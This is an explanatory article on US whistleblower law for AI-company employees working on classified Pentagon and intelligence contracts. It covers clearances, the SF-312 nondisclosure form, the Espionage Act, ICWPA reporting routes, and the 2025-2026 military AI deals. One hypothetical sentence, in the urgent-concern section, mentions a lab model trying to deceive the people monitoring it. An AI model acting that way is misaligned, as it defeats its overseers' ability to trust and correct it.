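# Whistleblowing on classified and national-security work at private AI companies

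## What classified work do AI companies do, and who does it?

American AI companies sell models to the US military and intelligence agencies, and they send engineers to make the models work there. Some of this work is classified, meaning the government has formally marked the information as secret and only approved people may receive it. An employee who sees something go wrong in classified work cannot legally describe the secret parts in public. Federal law lets the employee report the problem to certain officials, and it forbids some employers from punishing some employees who do. Congress and the president made most of these rules before large language models existed.

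In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company holds a security clearance, meaning the government has found her eligible to see classified information. She works at a military site where analysts use her company's model to condense field reports. When she compares the summaries with the originals, she finds that the model often drops words that mark doubt, turning "possible weapons store, single source" into "weapons store". She tells the officer in charge, who likes the tool and does nothing. Her manager at the company has no clearance, so she is not allowed to show him the examples. The colleagues who trained the model might know why it does this, but they have no clearance either. She thinks the fault could get someone killed, and she wants to tell somebody who can act on it.

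### Levels, clearances and need to know

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect if the information got out: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. (Information about the design of nuclear weapons has a separate system under the Atomic Energy Act.) The order applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A commercial AI model therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous. But the field reports that analysts feed into it may be classified, and a summary of a Secret report is normally Secret too.

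An employer with classified work must sponsor an employee for a security clearance, because individuals cannot apply on their own. Government investigators look into her finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an agency decides whether to trust her with secrets up to a given level. The agency can later revoke the clearance, and courts seldom review that decision. The company also needs its own approval, called a facility clearance. Before granting it, officials examine who owns the company and whether foreigners have influence over it, and the most senior managers must generally hold clearances themselves. At a company that mainly sells commercial software, most of the staff will still have no clearance, so an engineer who has one may report to a manager with whom she cannot discuss her classified work.

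To see classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know," which means that whoever holds the information has judged that the person requires it for an authorized government task. Some information is restricted further. Agencies divide sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Special access programs similarly restrict information about, for example, a new weapon whose existence the military wants very few people to know about. For the most sensitive of these programs, the secretary of defense may limit reports to the leading members of a few congressional committees. These restrictions also limit whom a whistleblower can tell. If the engineer's analysts work inside a compartment, an investigator with a Top Secret clearance may still be the wrong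 person to tell until someone admits him to it.

The engineer is a contractor employee, meaning that she works for a company the government has hired rather than for the government itself. This status determines which whistleblower laws apply to her. The investigator she is most likely to meet works for an inspector general, the official inside an agency who looks into waste, fraud, abuse and reprisals. Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, which gives them some independence from the people who run a program.

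Whistleblowing and leaking can involve the same facts, and differ mostly in who receives the information and how. If the engineer gives her comparison of summaries and originals to an inspector general's cleared investigator through an approved channel, she is making the kind of report that whistleblower law is meant to protect. Giving the same pages to a journalist is leaking, however good her reasons, and she risks prosecution as well as her job. In everyday speech, people call someone a whistleblower because they approve of what the person revealed, but that approval has little effect on whether the disclosure is legally protected.

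### The deals, from July 2025 to December 2026

Until recently, few employees of the large AI companies could have found themselves in the engineer's position. This changed on July 14, 2025, when the Defense Department (which the administration has also called the Department of War since that September) announced awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Each award was worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Officials listed warfighting, intelligence and office systems as areas of use but did not name particular missions.

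The paperwork for the 2025 deals was not made public for another year. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept got by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis of the AI tools that now run on the department's classified networks. The legal form of such deals affects which whistleblower laws apply. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies military uses of AI, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Engineers who work that closely with the department will see how it uses their products.

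Anthropic's model Claude was on the classified networks early, running inside Maven, a military toolkit from the data company Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said the Pentagon had relied solely on one model in that period. In a subsequent contract dispute, Anthropic wanted a guarantee that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). This label allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose products it considers a danger to its systems.

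OpenAI announced a deal for classified military settings within hours. According to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend the agreement. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, described a surge of military interest in smaller companies, including Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. Smack, a 19-person startup, had already delivered planning software to the Marine Corps, and EdgeRunner signed a long-delayed Space Force contract within weeks of the dispute becoming public.

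The largest expansion came on May 1, 2026, when the department announced agreements to put AI from seven firms on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then included xAI) and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined them a few hours later. The agreements covered networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still settling the details, and that officials gave no dates for when the models would be available. The eight approvals are therefore weak evidence of how many companies had staff working on classified systems that month.

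In June, a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on without the government's prior approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. This limits what the vendors' staff may do when they find a fault. If an engineer found that such a model was leaving out expressions of uncertainty, the company would have to tell the government about the problem and get its approval before replacing the model.

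Much military use of AI involves no classified information. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Plans to add Claude had collapsed with the contract dispute. Someone who sees ChatGPT mishandle a planning document on GenAI.mil may owe duties of confidence to an employer or a customer, but the person they tell would not ordinarily need a security clearance.

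Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. All the work in Maven had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

The department labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on each. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, ruled against the government in the first case. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. That ruling was still in effect on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation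 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which is the last step reported as of early December 2026.

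Anthropic could argue its case in public because the dispute was about contract terms, which its executives were free to discuss. It also had lawyers and other interested customers. An employee whose complaint rests on what a model did inside a classified system isn't free to discuss it publicly and doesn't have a company's resources.

### Four kinds of employee

The engineer belongs to one of four groups whose legal positions differ, sometimes sharply.

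Some employees hold clearances and work on contracts with intelligence agencies, such as the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Little about such work is public. In May 2026, Breaking Defense relayed reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the president's ban. If the reports were right, Anthropic may still have had an intelligence agency as a customer while it was losing its place on the military's classified networks. The specific customer matters because the NSA, though part of the Defense Department, comes under the whistleblower law for intelligence agencies.

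Others, like the engineer with the faulty summaries, hold clearances and work on a defense contract. OpenAI has real employees in this position. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company promises that cleared "forward-deployed" engineers will help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be involved. (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.) Under the agreement, intelligence agencies such as the NSA can't use OpenAI's models without a separate contract, as CDO Magazine noted. An engineer who moved from the defense contract to an intelligence contract could be covered by a different whistleblower law, even if she kept the same desk and worked on the same model.

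A much larger group without clearance builds the model that the government then deploys. Suppose a researcher at the company's headquarters finds, in ordinary testing on public documents, that the model's summaries leave out words that express doubt. He can describe his results without revealing a secret because he has seen nothing classified. But he may not know that military analysts rely on the summaries, and the engineer who does know may not be allowed to give him the details, so each has only part of the information needed for a complaint. In a firm as small as Smack Technologies, one person might well do both jobs, but a complaint from a staff of 19 would be hard to keep anonymous.

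The last group consists of employees who have no clearance but learn of a secret arrangement between their company and the government. An accountant may notice payments from a customer that no one will name, or a data-centre technician may receive orders to set aside machines for a project that does not appear on any list. The existence of the arrangement may be classified, but employees with no training in the rules have no reliable way to tell, and asking a colleague could spread the secret. They also may not know that there is an office they can call, which cleared employees learn about in their security briefing.

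The groups can overlap, and people move between them as contracts begin and end.

### Secrecy and oversight

The engineer's complaint would be useful to an enemy, who could plant weak reports knowing that the model would turn them into firm statements. Even a vague public account would reveal which model analysts at a certain site use and for what purpose. The government also has reason to doubt that each employee can judge the danger alone, because need-to-know rules let most of them see only part of a program. The engineer may not know, for instance, that a second team checks every summary against its source.

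But there is also a case for letting someone outside the program learn of the fault. The officials who chose a tool have some stake in its success, and legislators cannot ask about a failure they have never heard of. The July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* from the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Defense Department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" and had not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools. Senator Warren is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, and secret briefings to committees would not show up in a public letter. Still, Biddle needed a lawsuit to get even redacted copies of the 2025 contracts, and by September 2026 had not received any company's classified-network contract except OpenAI's.

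Outsiders depend heavily on the people who work on classified networks to learn what happens there. OpenAI lists its cleared staff among the protections in its agreement, alongside its contract terms and its control over its own safety systems. How much protection those staff provide depends partly on whom they may tell when the model fails and the customer accepts the failure.

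## What may a cleared employee say, and to whom?

Before the engineer can read any field reports, she must sign Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, which is a contract between her and the United States, separate from anything she has signed with her employer. She promises never to give classified information to anyone unless she has confirmed that the government has authorized that person to receive it, or has written permission from the responsible agency. The promise covers conversations and unmarked papers as well as marked documents, and it continues after she leaves the job. If she is unsure whether a fact is classified, she must check with an authorized official before sharing it more widely. If she breaks the agreement, she can lose her clearance and her job, and the government can claim any money she makes from the disclosure. The official *Classified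 Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the form with the relevant laws and answers to common questions.

If her analysts work inside an intelligence compartment, she also signs Form 4414, the agreement for sensitive compartmented information. This form adds prepublication review, so a government office must check certain writing, even fiction, before she shows it to anyone without access. A Justice Department rule, *Prepublication review* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this term for everyone with access to compartmented information. The government can penalize her for skipping review even if no secret gets out. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not argue that the book contained classified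 information.

Under the government's industrial security rules, a company with a classified contract also generally needs its customer's approval before it releases even unclassified information about the contract to the public. A conference talk on how soldiers use the model would probably need that approval, but a private complaint to an investigator cleared to hear it would not.

The engineer must also keep quiet about secrets that have already leaked. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) quotes an NSA policy that bars people with access from confirming or denying information about the agency that appears in public, unless they have prior approval. An Anthropic employee who knew whether the press reports about Mythos and the NSA were right would need that approval before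 saying so. An employee also cannot declassify something because she thinks officials are hiding a mistake. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and she can formally challenge a classification on that ground, but she has to treat the information as secret until the challenge succeeds.

### Why a good motive is no defense

An employee who leaks can also go to prison, mainly under two sections of title 18 of the US Code. Section 793, the core of the Espionage Act of 1917, makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone "not entitled to receive it". If the information was passed on by word of mouth, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The information need not be marked classified, but courts have required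 proof that the government kept it closely held. Wrongly keeping defense documents can also be a crime under section 793.

Section 798 covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, including what agencies learn from intercepted messages. Under this section, prosecutors do not have to show that the person had reason to expect harm. If the engineer's field reports drew on intercepted calls, leaking them could break both laws. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison.

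Neither section has an exception for disclosures in the public interest. A person acts "willfully" if they meant to disclose the information and knew that this was unlawful, which is usually true of someone who leaks to expose wrongdoing. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed The Intercept a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems because she thought officials were keeping the truth from the public. She pleaded guilty to one count under section 793 and received a sentence of five years and three months. Because of her plea, no jury considered her reasons, but the law would have given a jury little basis to acquit her for them. A judge can consider motive when sentencing.

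### Whom can she tell?

An employee with a classified complaint needs to take it to someone authorized to hear it. To be legally protected from reprisal, she also needs to report a serious enough problem to a recipient recognized by the relevant whistleblower law. These laws usually cover lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She generally needs a reasonable belief rather than proof. Each of the two contractor laws has its own list of recipients, so a legal disclosure can still leave her unprotected. If the engineer shows her examples to a cleared teammate on the same project, she commits no crime, but the teammate may not be on either law's list.

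She can give the classified examples to a supervisor who has the right clearance and a need to know. The officer in charge at her site has both, but her manager at the company does not. She may be able to reproduce the fault with public documents and show her manager those results, as long as she does not reveal what the analysts use the model for. The same limits apply to the company's compliance office, whose staff often have no clearance and whose hotline and email are not approved for classified information. A cleared company has a facility security officer, who can tell her which colleagues may hear the details and where they can meet.

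An inspector general's office has cleared investigators and is usually the safest place to take classified evidence, but an employee still has to send it the right way. The NSA Office of the Inspector General, for example, tells people not to submit classified complaints through its unclassified website and to contact the office to make arrangements. Her first message can simply say that she works on a certain contract and has a classified concern. If the work is in a compartment, she should mention, without naming the compartment, that the investigator may need special access.

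The House and Senate intelligence committees can receive classified complaints about intelligence work if the employee follows the steps the law sets for reaching them. Committee members have access to secrets through their office, without a clearance investigation, while their staff hold clearances and work in secure rooms. The armed services committees have similar arrangements for military programs outside intelligence. Other members of Congress have no general right to hear secrets from these programs. The engineer could tell her own representative that she has a complaint about military AI and needs help reaching the right committee, but she should leave out the details.

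Many people would call a lawyer first, which is risky because attorney-client confidentiality does not authorize a lawyer to hear classified information. Even a lawyer with a clearance needs the agency's permission to receive the classified facts of a particular case. The engineer can still tell a lawyer when she complained, how her manager reacted, what kind of contract the company has, and which unclassified agreements she signed. The lawyer can use those facts to work out which office she should go to and what deadlines apply.

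The engineer cannot lawfully give a journalist any classified information. Her employer could still fire her for sharing unclassified information, because neither contractor law covers disclosures to the press. Most federal civil servants are better protected, since their whistleblower law can cover a disclosure to the press if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release.

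### The statement of rights

Congress has tried to use its spending laws to keep employees from thinking that a lifelong secrecy agreement forbids all of these conversations. Since 1988, nearly every year's laws have barred agencies from using federal money to implement or enforce a nondisclosure agreement that lacks a prescribed statement about whistleblowing. The current version is section 743 of a division of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026. Under the statement, the agreement leaves existing rights and duties unchanged, including those that concern classified information, communications to Congress and reports to an inspector general. The statement notifies signers of these rights but does not create new ones, and it does not authorize anyone new to receive classified information.

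The NSA Office of the Inspector General noted that the full requirement applies to agreements that government employees sign. Agencies may write different terms for people who do intelligence work but aren't government employees, which would include an AI company's engineers. Those agreements must still make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress or an authorized official that are essential to reporting a "substantial violation of law". This minimum is narrower than the usual list of subjects. For example, a model that drops the word "possible" from a report may be dangerous without breaking any law. In practice, contractor employees often see the full statement because they too sign Standard Form 312 and Form 4414, and the inspector general found the current wording in both.

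The NSA's own agreements were much worse. In the evaluation, dated August 18, 2026, the inspector general reported that the agency could not produce a complete list of its nondisclosure agreements and had no central office responsible for them. Investigators searched its systems and found five that the NSA had written itself. None had the required statement, and four did not mention whistleblower protections. The statement was also missing from five other documents that implied a duty of secrecy but were not labeled nondisclosure agreements, and from the template for the electronic sheets that people acknowledge when they enter a compartment.

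The evaluation left out agreements that only non-employees sign, so it does not measure what the NSA gives contractors. But the inspector general warned that the agency's "affiliates", a term that includes more than its employees, might acknowledge an electronic sheet without realizing that they can still report wrongdoing. An AI engineer joining an NSA compartment could be one such affiliate. NSA employees get annual whistleblower training, which may make up for some of the missing text. The agency accepted all three recommendations, including one to revise every deficient agreement, but as of August it had not yet made the corrections it planned. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* had found similar failures outside the intelligence agencies, at the nuclear regulator.

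If an agreement lacks the required statement, the spending law restricts what the agency can do to enforce it, but the employee is still bound by the Espionage Act and by any valid Standard Form 312 they have signed.

A separate procurement rule covers agreements that companies write for their own staff. Since January 19, 2017, it has barred federal contractors from making employees sign terms that stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to an agency's designated investigators, as Toomey explained in *Time to Review Internal Confidentiality Agreements*. According to LexBlog's *Confidentiality Agreement Rule Poses New HR-Related Compliance Burden for Contractors* (2017), contractors had to tell staff that conflicting terms in older agreements no longer applied, and they must include the rule in their subcontracts. The rule would prohibit a term in an AI company's standard employment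 agreement that forbade all contact with government investigators.

The rule does not apply to confidentiality agreements that employees sign "at the behest of a Federal agency", under the definition in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017). It therefore does not restrict Standard Form 312. The rule also concerns reports to investigators, so it does not guarantee that an employee can go to Congress. It takes effect through a clause in procurement contracts, and some of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are not procurement contracts.

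The administration has meanwhile proposed a standard agreement for the government's own workforce. The Office of Personnel Management's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), published on May 27, would cover nonpublic information about internal operations, procurement and similar matters, even when it is unclassified. Agencies could choose whether to use it. The office says the form adds no new restrictions and expressly preserves lawful whistleblowing. Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* that the proposal drew more than 30,000 comments, and that critics said it would violate the First Amendment and discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who had asked for the NSA review, was among the critics, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog*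 (2026).

The engineer would not have to sign this form, which is for federal employees. The analysts who sit beside her might have to, and that could make them more reluctant to support her account. The plan was not yet final in mid-November, when two House Democrats introduced a bill to bar agencies from spending money to complete or implement it, as Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*.

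### The waiver for UFO witnesses

The executive branch can also loosen secrecy agreements. On September 14, 2026, the Pentagon issued a waiver for current and former officials, service members and contractors who know secrets about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. President Trump had ordered agencies to gather their records on the subject for possible release, under a project called PURSUE. The waiver lifts the civil and administrative penalties in these people's nondisclosure agreements, including agreements for special access programs, when they talk to the project's representatives, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon offers new 'targeted legal relief' for UAP whistleblowers*.

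The waiver gives witnesses a new authorized recipient, but it does not let them talk to reporters or the public. Having an authorized recipient should also reduce the risk of prosecution, since section 793 punishes disclosures to people who are not entitled to the information. One practical gap at the start was that the Pentagon did not identify the representatives when Vincent asked who they were.

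Officials could do something similar for AI, for example by authorizing cleared employees to show classified examples of model failures to a named team of safety researchers at the company or in government. That would solve much of the engineer's problem, because the people best able to explain the missing words would be allowed to see them. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep such a team small, but the UFO waiver shows that officials can open a new channel despite an existing nondisclosure agreement.

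### Employees without a clearance

An employee who has never held a clearance has not signed Standard Form 312, so he is not bound by it. The Espionage Act can still apply to him, because section 793 also covers people who have defense information without permission. In 2005 prosecutors charged two uncleared lobbyists for a pro-Israel group with passing on secrets that officials had told them. The judge agreed that the law could apply to them but required strong proof of their state of mind, including a bad-faith reason to believe that the information could cause harm. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. An uncleared employee who makes an honest mistake is somewhat better protected than a cleared one, but he would be unwise to rely on that.

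If the engineer accidentally emails a classified summary to the researcher at headquarters, the researcher should not forward it or keep a copy as evidence. He should tell the facility security officer, who can deal with the breach. If he thinks the company will cover up the breach, he can also call an inspector general, say that he has received something that may be classified, and ask how to hand it over.

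Guesses are harder to handle. An accountant who notices payments from an unnamed customer may guess that her company serves an intelligence agency. A deduction from ordinary business records is not automatically classified, but the company's relationship with the agency may be, and the government can classify a combination of facts that are harmless separately. She can safely ask the security officer or an inspector general about her guess in general terms. Posting it online could expose a real secret, even if she never learns that she was right.

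The researcher who finds the model's fault through public documents has the most freedom to speak, although his employment agreement might still restrict him. He should be careful about saying where the military uses the model, since that detail may be classified even if the fault is not.

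## How does a complaint reach an inspector general and Congress?

The engineer could report the missing words only to an inspector general. If she also wants Congress to know about them, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) provides the main route. She sends her complaint to an inspector general, who has a deadline for passing it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has a deadline for passing it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

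Despite its name, the act gives her no remedy if her company fires her for using it. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2022), a report for Congress, dates the first specific protections against reprisal to 2012 and those for contractor employees to 2018.

Three statutes now set out the route in mostly similar words. Section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code covers inspectors general throughout the intelligence community, the group of 18 agencies and parts of departments that do intelligence work. Section 3033 of title 50 covers the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), whose remit includes all 18, and section 3517 covers the CIA's inspector general.

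### Who can file, and with whom

Contractor employees can use the route on the same terms as government employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, employees of contractors for the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency or either of the two satellite intelligence agencies may file with the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspectors general inside those four agencies can accept complaints on the Defense Department inspector general's behalf. Employees of FBI contractors may go to the Justice Department's inspector general, and employees of CIA contractors may go to the CIA's. The ICIG takes complaints from contractor employees across the whole intelligence community.

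The engineer works on a defense contract, so her eligibility depends partly on who her analysts are. The intelligence community includes the intelligence branches of the armed services but not the Defense Department as a whole. If the analysts belong to Army intelligence, she can probably file with the ICIG. If they are operations staff who read field reports, the ICWPA may not cover her complaint. She could still go to the Defense Department's inspector general, but then nobody would have to tell Congress by a set deadline. OpenAI's engineers could face this problem, because the company's agreement with the department leaves out intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

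The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) accepts complaints from "an employee of a contractor to the intelligence community". This category does not require the employee to work on the intelligence contract or hold a clearance. If an AI company has an NSA contract, a researcher at its headquarters who found a fault in public documents could plausibly file a complaint.

Under a December 2024 amendment, if someone without the right clearance gives classified information to an inspector general and otherwise follows the security rules, the law treats the disclosure as authorized. Such a disclosure does not violate a nondisclosure agreement or the secrecy laws. The amendment does not excuse taking classified papers home or keeping them.

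The same amendments let former employees use this route if the complaint concerns their time in the job. Section 416 expressly includes former contractors, while PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, an April 2026 copy of the ICIG's statute, mentions only former employees. An engineer who has lost her job should therefore cite section 416.

### The 21-day timetable

The engineer should state in writing that she intends to report her complaint to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. Since December 2024, that period has started when the employee confirms that intention, so it may never start if she doesn't mention Congress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives the old rule, which counted the 14 days from receipt. If she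 has no secure way to write the complaint down, the inspector general must help her or make a written record of what she says.

When an agency's own inspector general accepts a complaint on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general, the agency's office has seven days to send it on. After judging the complaint's credibility, the responsible inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or, if the engineer filed with the ICIG, to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. That official has seven days to forward it to the congressional committees and may attach comments. Congress should have the complaint within 21 days of the engineer's confirmation. The inspector general must also tell her about each step within three days.

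The statutes are less clear about complaints that an inspector general does not find credible. Under the original CIA provision, the inspector general forwarded a complaint only if it appeared credible. Congress changed that rule in 2001, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency*. An inspector general must now send the agency head the credibility finding "together with the complaint", whatever the finding is, and the agency head must forward both to Congress. Read literally, this sends every complaint to Congress. But DeVine described the duty as covering only credible complaints, and the statutes give that view some support. They let an employee contact the committees herself if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible, a right she would hardly need if Congress were going to receive the complaint anyway.

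She can also contact the committees herself if the inspector general passes on an inaccurate version of her complaint. In either case, she must first give the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice of her plan to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the agency head's directions for doing so securely, such as where to meet and how to move the documents. The current law sets no deadline for giving her these directions.

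Her right to go directly to the intelligence committees depends on what the inspector general does. If the inspector general finds her complaint credible and passes it on accurately, but the agency head refuses to forward it, the statutes do not expressly let her take it to the committees herself. She also cannot ask a court to order the agency head to act, because the law bars judicial review of how officials handle these complaints. But she may tell any member or staffer of the committees that she has filed a complaint, with which inspector general, and on what date. She can do this without revealing anything classified, and a committee that knows about the complaint can ask for it.

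If a complaint about an agency head gives that person a conflict of interest, section 416 lets them return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for a defense agency, to the secretary of defense as well. The ICIG's own statute has no such provision for a complaint about the director.

Congress has not changed these rules since 2024. The intelligence act for 2026, Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), did not amend section 416, judging by the amendment history in PolicyRisk's copy of *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (last updated September 2026).

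### What counts as an urgent concern

This route is for complaints that raise an "urgent concern". A complaint about an AI model would usually have to describe a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency or violation of a law or executive order relating to the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. The problem must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy. Other urgent concerns are making a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, willfully withholding such a fact from Congress, and retaliating against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

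The engineer can report a serious "deficiency" without showing that anyone broke the law, but the statutes do not define "serious". The officials who bought the language model presumably expected some mistakes, so one bad summary might look like an ordinary software fault. She would have a much stronger case if she had checked 200 summaries, found that 60 had dropped a warning about uncertainty, and could show that analysts had relied on some of those 60.

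Many warnings about AI would fail because they do not concern an intelligence activity. Summarizing field reports for analysts probably qualifies, but summarizing a truck depot's maintenance reports would not, even if the same model dropped the same words from both. Targeting is harder to classify, because analysts who identify a building as a weapons store are doing intelligence work, while the officer who orders a strike on it is running a military operation. A complaint about a targeting model would be safer if it focused on the analysts' work.

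The activity must also belong to the federal government. Suppose the researcher at headquarters learns that his company skipped a safety test, or that a model in its laboratory tried to deceive the people monitoring it. This is evidence about a private company's conduct, so he would need to connect it to the government's intelligence work, perhaps by showing that an agency received the untested version. Because he has no clearance, he may not be allowed to know which version the agency uses.

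For a model on a classified network, national security is usually the easiest requirement to meet, though an office assistant that gets employees' leave balances wrong would not meet it. Meeting this requirement is not enough by itself. A warning that a commercial model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would plainly involve national security, but it would not be an urgent concern unless the danger also related to a federal intelligence activity.

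The exclusion for policy disagreements would cover many objections that AI employees might feel strongly about. An engineer who believes that no model should help choose targets disagrees with a policy, however good her reasons, and so does an employee who thinks the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. Either would do better to identify a law or order that a particular use violates. The exclusion could also apply to the engineer with the faulty summaries. The officer in charge might reply that faster reporting is worth some lost detail, and an inspector general could see this as a disagreement about an acceptable error rate. DeVine noted that whistleblower protections do not extend to differences over analysis or strategy unless there is a reasonable concern about legality. The engineer with the faulty summaries should therefore present the fault as a measured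 failure in the product and avoid arguing about whether analysts should use AI.

A false statement to Congress could give her a better case. Her complaint would fit the definition closely if an agency had told a committee that a person checks every summary and she knew that nobody did. A salesperson's false assurance to the agency would not count unless someone repeated it to Congress. Official statements about AI may become more common. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require reports to the committees on novel uses of AI and a review of its role in lethal targeting. Employees could compare those reports with what they see at work.

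Congress widened the definition of an urgent concern in December 2022. Until then, the problem had to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG had to concern an activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The Senate committee's bill would have gone further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022), by letting employees approach Congress directly whether or not an inspector general had found an urgent concern, as long as they followed stricter security steps. The current statutes don't include that right.

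The printed text of section 416 still contains the old definition. Congress moved the section into title 5 using the wording in force on October 19, 2021, so the text omits the 2022 changes, which are listed in a note beneath it. Those changes still apply because the law treats later amendments to the old version as amendments to the new one, as the U.S. House of Representatives explains in its notes on a bill to correct the text.

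A complaint that is not an urgent concern can still lead to an investigation, but the timetable for telling Congress does not apply. The ICIG may investigate reports from anyone about lawbreaking, mismanagement or a danger to public safety in programs that the Director of National Intelligence oversees.

### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 a member of the intelligence community complained to the ICIG about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a candidate for president, and Biden's son. Michael Atkinson, the ICIG, found within 14 days that the complaint was credible and an urgent concern. He reasoned that protecting elections from foreign interference was part of the intelligence agencies' work. He sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director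 of National Intelligence, who by law had seven days to forward it.

Maguire first asked the White House whether the call was subject to executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. By his account, White House lawyers told him that much of it was. His office also consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Department of Justice that issues legal opinions for the executive branch. On September 3, that office concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, reasoning that the president was not a member of the intelligence community and that his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. It said officials should send allegations of crime outside intelligence work to the Justice Department, not to the intelligence committees.

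Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, under a separate duty to notify them of differences he could not resolve with the director. According to DeVine, he pointed out that earlier directors had allowed complaints to go to Congress even when the ICIG had found no urgent concern. Maguire forwarded the complaint on September 25, after the White House had released its record of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him.

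In October 2019, nearly 70 federal inspectors general signed a letter asking the Justice Department to withdraw or change its legal opinion. They argued that the department had substituted its own judgment for the ICIG's, and that employees would be less willing to come forward if other officials could overrule an inspector general. The department stood by its opinion.

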